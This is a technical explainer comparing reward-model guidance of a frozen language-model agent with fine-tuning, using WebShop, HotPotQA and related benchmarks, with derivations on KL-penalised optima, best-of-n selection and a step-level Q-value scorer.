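# Guiding a fixed language-model agent with an external reward model, compared with fine-tuning the agent

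## Agents, scorers and fine-tuning

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in an environment, such as a website or a simulated household, by taking an action, reading the result and acting again until the task ends. Developers have two broad ways to make such an agent succeed more often. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its weights. Or they can keep the weights fixed, have the agent propose several actions or make several complete attempts, and use a separate model, called a scorer, to rate them and pick one. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, similarly divides the field into strategies that update the model and strategies that only steer its output.

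Guiding an agent with a scorer suits developers who rent a model through a company's interface and have no access to its weights. In principle, they can also reuse the same scorer with a different agent. Experiments are needed to show whether the scorer still helps when the new agent is weaker or stronger, and how guidance compares with fine-tuning.

### The agent loop

*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The task is to buy black anti-slip women's sandals for less than 50 dollars. The agent, built on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, starts at a search page. It writes a line of reasoning and then an action, in this case a search query, and the shop returns an observation, in this case a list of products. The agent then has to click a product, set the colour and click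 the buy button, which ends the attempt. The complete record of actions and observations is called a trajectory. The agent chooses each action based on the state, which consists of the task and the record so far.

Reward comes only at the end. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, define it as

reward = type match × (attributes met + options met + price met) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

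where "price met" is 1 or 0 and the type match lowers the result for a product of the wrong kind. If the sandals request counts as one attribute (anti-slip), one option (black) and a price limit, the right sandals in beige earn 2/3.

Searches and clicks along the way earn no reward. When GPT-4o-mini took its most likely action at every step, it clicked a pair of black pumps priced at 100 dollars, wrote that they were neither anti-slip sandals nor within the price limit, and then repeatedly issued an empty action. It received a reward of 0 at the end, which doesn't show which step of a long attempt went wrong.

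### What a scorer estimates

An outcome reward model rates a finished attempt, while a process reward model rates single steps during the attempt. Step ratings can steer the agent away from the pumps before the attempt is lost, but they require more computation. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) models this trade-off as a number between 0 (score only the finished solution) and 1 (score every step).

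Outcome reward models are easier to train because finished attempts already have rewards, while single steps must be labelled separately. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists human annotators, automatic procedures and mixtures of the two as sources of step labels. A common automatic procedure for agents is to run the task to its end several times from a given step and average the final rewards.

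That average estimates the Q-value, $Q(s,a)$: the expected final reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Take some invented numbers. From the results page, the agent ends with an average reward of 0.8 after clicking the sandals and 0.1 after clicking the pumps. Those are the two Q-values. If it clicks each half the time, its expected reward from that page, $V(s)$, is 0.45. The advantage is the difference,

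$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which gives +0.35 for the sandals and −0.35 for the pumps. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, describe scorers of both types. Among candidates for the same step the two quantities give the same ranking, since $V(s)$ is the same for all of them. They can disagree when a procedure compares candidates from different states: a mediocre action on a promising page may have a higher Q-value than the best action on a hopeless one.

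A Q-value also depends on which agent finishes the task. The pumps have a higher Q-value for an agent that usually recovers from a wrong click than for one that gets stuck there. A scorer fitted to one agent's attempts therefore estimates how well that agent is likely to do, which gives reason, even without experiments, to doubt that it will suit another agent equally well.

Some scorers need no training. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) includes a prompt for getting an ordinary language model to rate a web action from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful).

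### Three selection procedures

In step-level selection, the agent samples n candidates for its next action, the scorer rates each, and only the highest-rated one goes to the environment. The agent then reads the new observation and the cycle repeats. In the sandals case, Zhai and colleagues sampled five clicks from the results page, with scores from −9.68 to −8.86. (These scores come from differences of log-probabilities, so only their order is meaningful.) The top score went to a pair of platform sandals priced below 17 dollars. The agent opened that page, chose black, bought the sandals and earned the full reward of 1. Three of the other four candidates were clicks on the same product, each preceded by different reasoning, and they got three different scores, so the score evidently depends on the reasoning text as well as the click.

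In best-of-N over trajectories, the agent makes N complete attempts from the same starting point. Only then does the scorer rate each attempt, and the highest-rated one counts as the result. Researchers also use the name for choosing by the environment's true reward, which no scorer could do in practice. Zhai and colleagues, for instance, use it this way in a comparison.

Beam search over steps keeps several unfinished attempts alive at once. Xia and colleagues set it out as follows:

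1. Sample W₁ × W₂ first actions.
2. Score the states they lead to.
3. Keep the W₁ highest-rated states and drop the rest.
4. From each survivor, sample W₂ next actions.
5. Repeat from the scoring step until every surviving attempt has ended.

The methods differ considerably in how many actions they sample and execute. The successful sandals purchase took four actions. With five candidates per step, step-level selection samples 20 actions for this purchase and executes 4. Best-of-5 samples 20 and executes all of them if each attempt is also four actions long. Beam search with both widths set to 5 samples 100.

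More computation does not guarantee a better result. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested all three procedures on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web search and file handling. Best-of-4 raised the score from 55.8 to 63.0, step-level selection to 58.8 and beam search to 57.0. Those gains amount to twelve, five and two more correct answers, so the results are only weak evidence that step-level selection is better than beam search.

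### Which procedures need a reset

These procedures are familiar from work on reasoning in text, and *LATTS* (2025) lists the same three. In algebra, discarding a line wastes only the computation that produced it, but an action on a website may have changed something before it is discarded.

Step-level selection needs no reset, because rejected candidates are never executed on the site. Best-of-N needs N fresh starts, and beam search needs either parallel copies of the environment or a way to return to an earlier state. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also tries several branches on the site itself. It returns to an earlier state by resetting the site and replaying the recorded actions, because the browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position.

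Best-of-N and beam search both fail when an action can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. By the time the scorer compares five finished attempts at booking a flight, the agent has bought five tickets. Dropping a branch in beam search does not refund a ticket already bought on that branch. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this problem for online orders and suggest a classifier that blocks irreversible actions during search. *WebOperator* (2025) instead discards all earlier states once such an action has gone through and restarts the search from the current state.

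Step-level selection compares actions safely, before any is taken, but this means choosing without seeing their consequences. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how much this reduces accuracy. GPT-4o picked the right one of ten web actions 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% of the time when it also saw the page each action would lead to. Their own agent uses a second model to predict the page that would follow each action and then scores the predictions, so it can compare actions without doing anything irreversible.

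A scorer that works in a single attempt can still require resets during training. Zhai and colleagues, for example, used tree search in a simulator to label the steps that trained theirs.

### Four kinds of fine-tuning

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, ran all four common kinds on the same small open model, Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Imitation of expert attempts, also called behavioural cloning or supervised fine-tuning, trains the agent on records of successful purchases by a person or a stronger model. Training raises the probability of each recorded action, given what came before it. The records include the shop's pages as context, but the training loss counts only the words of the actions.

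Training an agent to imitate its own successes is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The agent attempts the training tasks, and the developers discard the failures and train it on the rest, often mixed with the expert records. The successful sandals purchase would go into the training set, but the agent would learn nothing from the attempt that stalled on the pumps, because that attempt would be discarded.

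Preference learning pairs a better and a worse attempt at the same task and trains the agent to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. It measures each likelihood against that of a reference model, which is the agent as it was before this round of training. In ETO, Song and colleagues pair the agent's failures with expert attempts. The ratio of the trained agent's likelihood to the reference model's can also be used to score attempts, so the mathematics of training and selection overlap.

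In reinforcement learning, the agent acts during training, and updates make the actions that led to high reward more likely. PPO, a widely used algorithm, limits how much each update can change the agent. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of a group of attempts.

These methods are often used in sequence. In the main comparison by Song and colleagues, the other three methods all start from an agent that has already been trained to imitate experts. When guidance beats fine-tuning in an experiment, it matters which kind of fine-tuning was used and how well that training went.

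### The benchmarks

Five sets of tasks recur in the experiments.

- WebShop contains 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests, and gives partial credit by the formula above.
- HotPotQA asks questions whose answers require searching several Wikipedia passages, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
- ALFWorld describes a household in text and sets chores there, also with a reward of 1 or 0.
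- SciWorld, or ScienceWorld in full, sets elementary science experiments in a text world, such as boiling a given substance, and gives partial credit for subgoals.
- WebArena-Lite is a reduced selection from WebArena, which has 812 tasks on working replicas of five websites, among them a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service.

WebShop has two measures of performance. The task score is the average reward times 100, and the success rate counts only perfect purchases. Yao and colleagues' best agent had a task score of 62.4 and a success rate of 28.7%.

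All-or-nothing rewards also make training harder. When Song and colleagues trained their agent with PPO, its average reward on WebShop rose slightly, from 63.1 to 64.2, but its score on familiar ALFWorld chores fell from 60.0 to 22.1. They attributed the drop to the instability of reinforcement learning, made worse by the binary reward.

### Stating a gain

The gain from guidance can be reported in points (the guided score minus the unguided one) or as a percentage of the unguided score. The choice can reverse a ranking of agents by gain, and so change whether guidance appears to help weaker agents more. On WebArena, Koh and colleagues' search raised the success rate of an agent built on Llama-3-70B from 7.6% to 10.1%, and that of one built on GPT-4o from 15.0% to 19.2%. The stronger GPT-4o agent gained more in points (4.2 against 2.5), but less in relative terms (28% against about 32%).

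The third measure divides the scorer's gain by the largest gain a perfect scorer could produce. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) separates coverage, the chance that at least one sampled candidate is good, from the quality of the final choice. Coverage sets the oracle ceiling, which is the score if the best candidate were always chosen. On 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a companion benchmark with images, Koh and colleagues' agent scored 24.5% without search, 37.0% with a scorer and 43.5% with the true reward instead of the scorer. The scorer therefore achieved 12.5 of the 19 available points, or about 66%. Even this ceiling is approximate, because the true reward in that experiment gave no credit for partial progress and so gave little guidance mid-task. Ceilings also differ between agents. A weak agent may have a low ceiling because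 none of its candidates is good, in which case even a perfect scorer would improve its results little.

All three measures depend on the unguided score, which can come from a greedy agent or from a random pick among sampled candidates. A greedy agent takes its single most likely output at each step. Guided agents have to sample with some randomness, since otherwise all their candidates would be the same, and a randomly sampled action may be worse or better on average than the greedy one. The difference between the guided and greedy scores therefore combines the effect of sampling with the effect of the scorer. Xia and colleagues found that best-of-5 with an untrained judge averaged 52.1 on their nine tasks, against 52.7 for the greedy agent. The judge may still have helped, because random attempts may average less than 52.1. Isolating the scorer's effect requires comparing it with a random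 pick from the same candidates. In the sandals case, none of the five sampled clicks led to the 100-dollar pumps, so a random pick would have avoided that mistake too.

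## How selection by score and training on the score are related mathematically

Selecting by score and training on the score both make an agent choose highly rated actions more often. Researchers compare them by how far each moves the agent from its original behaviour, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of an action's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the actions the new agent takes. It is 0 if the behaviour hasn't changed, and it grows as the new behaviour differs more from the old.

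### The optimum of training with a penalty

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for leaving the reference model. Without it, the agent can lose other abilities or learn to exploit errors in the reward. In a single state, training then aims to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the new agent's probability of taking action $a$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence.

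Adding a little probability to an action changes this total at the rate $Q(a) - \beta\log(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)) - \beta$. At the maximum the rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise moving probability from a low-rate action to a high-rate one would still raise the total. So $Q(a) - \beta\log(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$ equals some constant $V$. Solving for $\pi(a)$, and requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, gives

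$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta},\qquad V=\beta\log Z.$$

The best new agent is the old one with each probability multiplied by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and the results rescaled.

Suppose the shopping agent is on the results page and has three possible actions. The table uses invented probabilities and Q-values, with $\beta = 0.2$.

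| Action | Old probability | Q-value | Multiplier $e^{Q/\beta}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the sandals | 0.30 | 0.8 | 54.6 | 16.38 | 0.834 |
| Open the next results page | 0.20 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 2.44 | 0.124 |
| Click the pumps | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 0.042 |

The products sum to $Z = 19.64$, and dividing each product by $Z$ gives the last column. The expected reward rises from 0.39 to 0.73. A stronger penalty keeps the agent's probabilities closer to their original values. The sandals have a probability of 43% with $\beta = 1$ and 97% with $\beta = 0.1$.

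A developer who knows the Q-values and can read the frozen agent's probabilities could apply the multipliers at every step and get exactly the agent that ideal training would produce, without changing any weights. In practice, an agent's action is a string of text, and there are too many possible strings to list, so developers approximate the formula by sampling a few candidates.

### The log-ratio as an advantage

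The formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}=Q(a)-V=A(a).$$

Anyone who has both the trained agent and its reference model can therefore compute each action's advantage without knowing the Q-values. In the example, multiplying the log-ratios by 0.2 gives +0.20 for the sandals, −0.10 for the next page and −0.50 for the pumps, which are the Q-values minus $V = 0.60$.

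This $V$ differs slightly from the plain average usually used to define an advantage. It is the new agent's average Q-value (0.73) minus the penalty for moving away from the old agent (0.14), which leaves 0.60. Opening the next page has a Q-value above the old agent's average of 0.39, but its advantage is negative and its probability falls because its Q-value is below the new agent's $V$.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the identity for single tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, and used it to explain preference learning. When a text only grows token by token, the log-ratios of a complete attempt add up to its total reward minus the value of the starting state. Two attempts at the same task share a starting state, so this unknown value cancels when training compares them, and only the log-ratios are needed. In *Neglected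 Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that the advantage identity also holds where the environment responds unpredictably, as websites and users do.

The identity is exact only for an agent that has reached the optimum. Real training stops earlier, so the log-ratio reflects whatever the training changed, and its usefulness as a scorer has to be tested experimentally.

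### Which Q-value belongs in the formula

When a task takes several steps, the Q-value in the formula must be the expected reward if the agent also acts optimally in later steps, minus the penalties it incurs along the way. A scorer trained on the unguided agent's average rewards instead estimates how well that agent would do from there without guidance.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give a small example in which the two disagree. The agent first chooses left or right. Left always earns 0.1. On the right there is a second choice, where the old agent picks an option worth 1 with probability 0.05 and an option worth 0 otherwise. The old agent's Q-values are 0.1 for left and 0.05 for right, so guidance based on them goes left, and with a weak enough penalty it does so almost always. But an agent that can improve its second choice as well should go right and collect the full reward.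 For environments that respond predictably, the correct value is

$$Q^*=\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{R/\beta}\right],$$

where $R$ is the final reward when the old agent finishes the task. With $\beta = 0.1$ this gives 0.70 for right and 0.1 for left. With $\beta = 1$ the penalty for changing the second choice is so heavy that left stays slightly ahead.

Step-level selection can have the same problem. If the agent samples five candidates at the second choice and the scorer ranks the good one highest whenever it appears, going right has a value of $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$, more than twice the value of going left. A scorer trained on the unguided agent's attempts would still favour going left, because its estimates don't include the benefit of selection at the second choice.

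The benefit of correcting the Q-values varies in practice. Zhou, Wang and colleagues guided the open model Llama 3 8B token by token on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the old model's Q-values raised accuracy from 69.1% to 77.8%, and the corrected ones raised it to 78.4%. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the old model's Q-values lowered accuracy from 25.4% to 24.9%, while the corrected ones raised it to 27.1% with less than half the KL divergence.

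Training can also miss the optimum and end up far from guidance that has the same mathematical target. The same researchers tested this on a task in which a model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. Ordinary pre-training teaches the model a shortcut, which is to pick one of the $d$ branches at random and follow it, so it succeeds with probability $1/d$. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and one form of preference learning did no better, and another form, DPO, reduced accuracy to 0. Guidance by a learned value function raised it to nearly 100%, even with the uncorrected Q-values.

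### What best-of-n does to the probabilities

The same calculation covers step-level selection, where the $n$ candidates are single actions, and best-of-N over complete attempts. Assume that the agent draws the candidates independently and that no two distinct outcomes have the same score. Let $F(a)$ be the old agent's probability of drawing something rated no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ its probability of drawing something rated strictly lower. All $n$ draws are rated no higher than $a$ with probability $F(a)^n$, so the chance that $a$ itself comes out on top is

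$$\pi^{(n)}(a)=F(a)^n-F^-(a)^n.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from this formula. For the three actions above and $n = 5$, the pumps are selected only if all five draws are pumps, which has probability $0.5^5 = 0.031$. The next page is selected with probability $0.7^5 - 0.5^5 = 0.137$, and the sandals with the remaining 0.832. Training with $\beta = 0.2$ gave almost the same probabilities, 0.042, 0.124 and 0.834.

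However, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the penalised optimum also depends on their size. If the sandals' Q-value dropped from 0.8 to 0.51, still just ahead of the next page, best-of-5 would choose them as often as before, but their probability under the penalised optimum would fall from 83% to 54%. A scorer used for selection therefore only needs to rank candidates correctly, but the gaps between its scores must also be sensible if they are used as training rewards.

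For the distance from the original agent, researchers had long used the formula

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that the right-hand side is only an upper bound. At $n = 5$ the bound is $1.609 - 0.8 = 0.809$, while the actual divergence in the sandals example is 0.710. The gap can grow without limit. With two equally likely outcomes, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2 = 0.693$, but the formula keeps growing with $n$. The bound is close when every outcome is so rare that the same one seldom appears twice among the candidates. This is more likely to hold for complete attempts, or for actions together with their reasoning text, than for bare clicks on a page with a few links. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by a different method.

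By definition, the penalised optimum has the highest expected score possible at its distance from the old agent. Best-of-n comes close, falling short by less than 0.001 in the sandals example. Beirami and colleagues also compared the two methods on a model with three outcomes of probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, ordered from worst to best. The methods could produce quite different probabilities, but at the same divergence they beat the original model at nearly the same rate.

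Selecting at every step moves the agent further than selecting once at the end. Beirami and colleagues showed that the bound applies to each selection separately and that these bounds add up. For a purchase that takes four actions, with five candidates for each, the total bound is $4 \times 0.809 = 3.24$, which best-of-N over complete attempts would reach only at about $N = 68$. Best-of-5 over complete attempts samples the same number of actions but has a bound of only 0.809. These figures are bounds rather than measured distances, but they suggest why step-level selection can have a large effect with few samples, and why a flawed scorer can do more damage when it is used at every step.

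### Actions the agent never proposes

Selection can only choose among actions the agent samples. If the agent never proposes opening the size menu, no scorer can choose it. Selection is also limited for rare actions, because the formula above implies that best-of-$n$ can raise an action's probability at most $n$-fold.

If the agent proposes an action once in 10,000 draws, a set of five candidates will include it about 0.05% of the time, and the developers would need almost 7,000 candidates for an even chance of seeing it. Beirami and colleagues plot a similar case with five outcomes, where the best outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The distribution hardly changes over a long range of $n$, until best-of-n begins to find the best outcome at around 10,000 samples.

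Penalised training has no such limit on the multiplier. If the rare action earns 1, everything else earns 0 and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and after normalisation the action's probability rises from 0.01% to 69%. However, an agent that learns from its own attempts has to try the action by chance first. Training can search once, over many tasks, and keep the result, while selection has to search again at every step. If the old probability is exactly zero, the new one is zero too. Imitating an expert avoids this, since the expert's records can contain actions that the agent would never have tried.

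### Gains for weaker and stronger agents

A small model shows how the gain from selection might depend on the agent. The agent proposes two candidates at each step, and each is good with probability $p$, independently of the other. If both are good or both are bad, the choice makes no difference. If one is good and one is bad, the scorer picks the good one with probability $q$. The chance of a good step is then $p^2 + 2p(1-p)q$. Without the scorer it is $p$, so the gain is

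$$p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

The first part, $p(1-p)$, is half the chance of a mixed pair. It depends only on the agent and is largest at $p = 0.5$. The second part depends only on the scorer and is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that guesses at random. The results below use $q = 0.8$, which makes the second part 0.6. The five-step columns assume that every step must be good for the task to succeed.

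| $p$ | One step: unguided → guided | Gain | Five steps: unguided → guided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.300 → 0.426 | 0.126 | 0.002 → 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 → 0.744 | 0.144 | 0.078 → 0.228 | 0.150 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 → 0.954 | 0.054 | 0.590 → 0.790 | 0.200 |
| 0.98 | 0.980 → 0.992 | 0.012 | 0.904 → 0.959 | 0.056 |

On a single step, the agent with $p = 0.3$ gains more than twice as much as the one with $p = 0.9$. On the five-step task, the weaker agent gains almost nothing, because even with help it rarely gets five good steps in a row. As tasks get longer, the largest gain moves to stronger agents, at about $p = 0.8$ for five steps and $p = 0.93$ for twenty. Above that peak, the gain shrinks as $p$ approaches 1.

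Benchmarks, however, report success on whole tasks. Unguided, an agent with $p = 0.8$ completes only 33% of five-step tasks, and one with $p = 0.93$ completes only about a quarter of twenty-step tasks. The model therefore predicts the largest gains for agents that fail most tasks but not nearly all of them.

Measuring the gain as a percentage again gives a different ranking. Guidance multiplies the five-step success rate by 5.8 at $p = 0.3$ and by 1.06 at $p = 0.98$, and in this model the weaker agent always has the larger relative gain. The scorer achieves 60% of the oracle gain (the gain from a perfect scorer) on one step at every $p$, but on five steps its share rises from 36% at $p = 0.3$ to 59% at $p = 0.98$, even though the scorer is equally accurate in both cases.

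Several of the assumptions are generous or harsh:

- The two candidates are independent. Real candidates often resemble each other, as when several sampled clicks lead to the same product. If their quality has correlation $\rho$, mixed pairs become rarer and the one-step gain shrinks by the factor $1 - \rho$.
- Each step is simply good or bad, and one bad step ruins the task. An agent that can go back from the wrong product page loses less, which makes long tasks behave more like short ones.
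- All steps are equally hard, and a guided choice now does not make later steps easier or harder.
- The unguided agent is a random pick between the two candidates, not a greedy agent.

The most doubtful assumption is that $q$ is the same for every agent. A strong agent's remaining mistakes may be subtle ones that the scorer also misses. If $q$ falls from 0.8 for the agent with $p = 0.6$ to 0.65 for the agent with $p = 0.9$, the stronger agent's five-step gain drops from 0.20 to 0.09, below the weaker agent's 0.15. The stronger agent gains less than the weaker one whenever its $q$ is below about 0.73. When $q$ is below 0.5, selection lowers the success rate. For example, at $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.4$, five-step success falls from 0.59 to 0.53. Whether guidance still helps stronger agents therefore depends heavily on how $q$ changes with the agent, which has to be measured.

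### Whether a small scorer caps a large model

*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that when existing methods use a small model to guide a large frozen one, the large model ends up imitating the small one and so cannot outperform it. If that were true of scorers in general, guidance would be useless for agents stronger than their scorer.

Their proof concerns a particular kind of guidance, in which the reward for each token is the logarithm of the probability that the small model gives it. Putting this reward into the penalised optimum produces

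$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{large}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{small}}(a)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of the guidance. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, even a slight preference of the small model outweighs everything else, and the combined model always picks the small model's favourite token. That much is correct.

The conclusion does not follow at ordinary weights. Suppose the large model gives the sandals, the next page and the pumps probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, while the small model gives them 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. With $\gamma = 1$, the combination chooses the sandals 73% of the time, more often than either model alone, because the small model correctly ranks the sandals above the next page. This falls to 64% with $\gamma = 10$ and 33% with $\gamma = 20$, and reaches 0 only in the limit. The proof describes what happens as the weight increases without limit, and developers can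 choose a smaller weight.

The log-probability form doesn't impose a ceiling by itself either. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, proved that it can express any reward on complete answers, up to a constant for each prompt that has no effect on the optimum. Their method uses this form at a finite weight, and they found that a scorer of 7 billion parameters can align a frozen model of 70 billion with human preferences. Shen and colleagues' own method also multiplies the two models' probabilities, so the limit in their proof applies to it as well. At the weights they used, their 7-billion-parameter guide brought a 70-billion-parameter model to a win rate of 82.5%, against 82.0% for the same large model after preference training. (A language model judged the answers against those of a fixed 7-billion-parameter model.)

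The theorem doesn't cover scorers that predict reward instead of supplying their own word probabilities. Zhou, Wang and colleagues used value models to guide Llama 3.1 70B on MATH, and accuracy rose from 60.6% to 63.1% with a 1-billion-parameter value model and to 64.1% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The gains were smaller for the older Llama 3 70B, from 45.6% to 46.4% and 46.7% respectively, and a majority vote over eight answers became very slightly less accurate. In these tests, the scorer's benefit grew gradually with its size.

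The proof does not apply to selection among sampled candidates, for the simpler reason that the large model writes every candidate. However much weight the scorer has, it can only choose among the large model's proposals. The two-candidate model represents the scorer only by $q$, its accuracy at telling good candidates from bad, and has no term for the scorer's own skill at the task. A bad scorer can still make the results worse by choosing poorly, but it cannot reduce the large model to producing the small model's answers.

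Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested nearly this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Search*. The large model writes several continuations of a text, and two small models, one tuned and one untuned, score each by the log-ratio of the probabilities they assign to it. The search keeps the best and repeats. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the small models had win rates of about 10% on their own, but their guidance raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, whose weights are not public, from 16.0% to 20.1%. These tests used single answers rather than agents acting in an environment, but they show that guidance can improve a model that already performs better than the scorer.

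## A Q-value model that picks actions in web shopping and question answering

In a paper published at the AAAI conference in 2025, Zhai and colleagues chose actions for agents on WebShop and HotPotQA using the same kind of score as *Weak-to-Strong Search*, a log-ratio between a tuned and an untuned small model. Their 1.3-billion-parameter scorer learned from the attempts of a single 3.8-billion-parameter agent. They compared guiding that agent with fine-tuning it, then used the same scorer, without retraining it, to guide three stronger agents.

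Zhai and colleagues argue for guidance partly because it works with closed models. Two of the stronger agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo, whose weights outside developers cannot train. The scorer needs only the text of the candidate actions, because it computes the log-ratio from its own two models and not from the agent's probabilities. A developer can therefore collect experience cheaply with a small open agent and use it to improve a closed one. This argument applies only when the weights are closed and the company doesn't offer fine-tuning as a service. For open models, they add that training an agent on one task can damage its other abilities and takes more hardware. Their fine-tuning runs needed two 80-gigabyte graphics processors, while the other experiments ran on a single 48-gigabyte one.

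### Labelling actions by tree search

To estimate which steps were good, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, with an agent built on Microsoft's small open model Phi-3-mini. For each training task, the search builds a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. It repeats four operations up to 30 times:

1. Selection: starting from the first state, move down the tree, each time to the child state $s$ with the highest value of $V(s)+\sqrt{2\ln N(\text{parent})/N(s)}$. Here $V(s)$ is the average reward of the attempts that passed through $s$, and $N$ counts visits. The square root favours states that the search has rarely visited.
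2. Expansion: at the end of this path, sample five next actions and carry out each of them.
3. Evaluation: let the agent continue from there until the task ends, and record the reward. An attempt that runs out of steps (10 on WebShop, 7 on HotPotQA) gets a fixed negative reward.
4. Backpropagation: update the average and the visit count of every state along the path.

The search stops early if an attempt earns the full reward of 1. In the simulated shop, the same click on the same page always leads to the same next page, so an action's estimated Q-value is the average stored at the resulting state.

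These estimates differ somewhat from the unguided agent's Q-values. The agent finishes each attempt without guidance, but the search returns more often to promising branches, so a state with one excellent continuation gets a higher average than it would from plain repeated attempts. This brings the estimates closer to the Q-values that apply when a scorer also guides the later steps.

The labels still depend on the skill of the agent that finishes the attempts. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) describes a fine-tuning method, IPR, that also labels WebShop steps by letting an agent finish the task several times. Its labels agreed with a rule-based score for WebShop pages on up to 82% of action pairs, and the agent that was best at the task produced the most accurate labels. Phi-3-mini needed little compute to produce labels, but they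 were probably not especially accurate, since its average reward on WebShop was only 0.30.

### Step-level preference learning

Thirty iterations give only a rough estimate of each Q-value, but telling a good action from a bad one is easier than predicting an action's exact value. Zhai and colleagues therefore trained the scorer on pairs of actions. In each tree, they took the finished attempt with the highest reward. At each step of that attempt, they labeled the action taken as preferred and the alternative with the lowest estimated Q-value as rejected. In the sandals task, a pair might contain a click on the sandals as the preferred action and a click on the pumps as the rejected one, both following the same request and search results.

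The training loss for a pair in state $s$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}\right),$$

where $a^+$ is the preferred action, $a^-$ is the rejected one, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. This is DPO, the preference-learning loss that ETO applies to complete attempts, used here on single actions. The model that learns from it is Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters. It never acts in the environment. At run time, Phi-1.5 and its untrained copy supply the log-ratios for step-level selection among five candidates.

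The method needs little preference data. On HotPotQA, fewer than 400 pairs, from about 250 questions, were enough for a clear improvement.

On new pairs from the same agent, the scorer ranked the preferred action higher 83% of the time on WebShop and 67% on HotPotQA. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to HotPotQA's all-or-nothing reward and to the early stopping, which make it harder to build finely graded pairs. With these accuracies as $q$ in the two-candidate model, the factor $2q-1$ is 0.66 for WebShop and 0.34 for HotPotQA, so the same agent would gain about twice as much per step on WebShop. Accuracy in actual use is probably lower, because the test pairs compare a good action with the worst alternative, and an agent's real candidates are often closer in quality.

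### Guidance and fine-tuning on the same agent

In the main comparison, every method used Phi-3-mini as the agent and training data from tree search. RFT is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. AgentEvol is similar but weights each attempt by its reward. The best-of-5 row shows the result of choosing the best of five complete attempts according to the environment's true reward.

| Method | WebShop | HotPotQA |
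|---|---|---|
| Unguided agent | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned with RFT | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuned with AgentEvol | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuned with ETO | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Best of 5 attempts by true reward | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Guided by the scorer | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Guidance has the highest score on both benchmarks, but each score is an average over only 100 test tasks. On HotPotQA, where every reward is 0 or 1, the standard error of the guided score is $\sqrt{0.35\times0.65/100}\approx0.05$. WebShop gives partial credit, which makes rewards less spread out, so its standard errors are probably between 0.035 and 0.05. The difference between two agents' scores has a standard error of about 0.05 to 0.07, or less if the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks.

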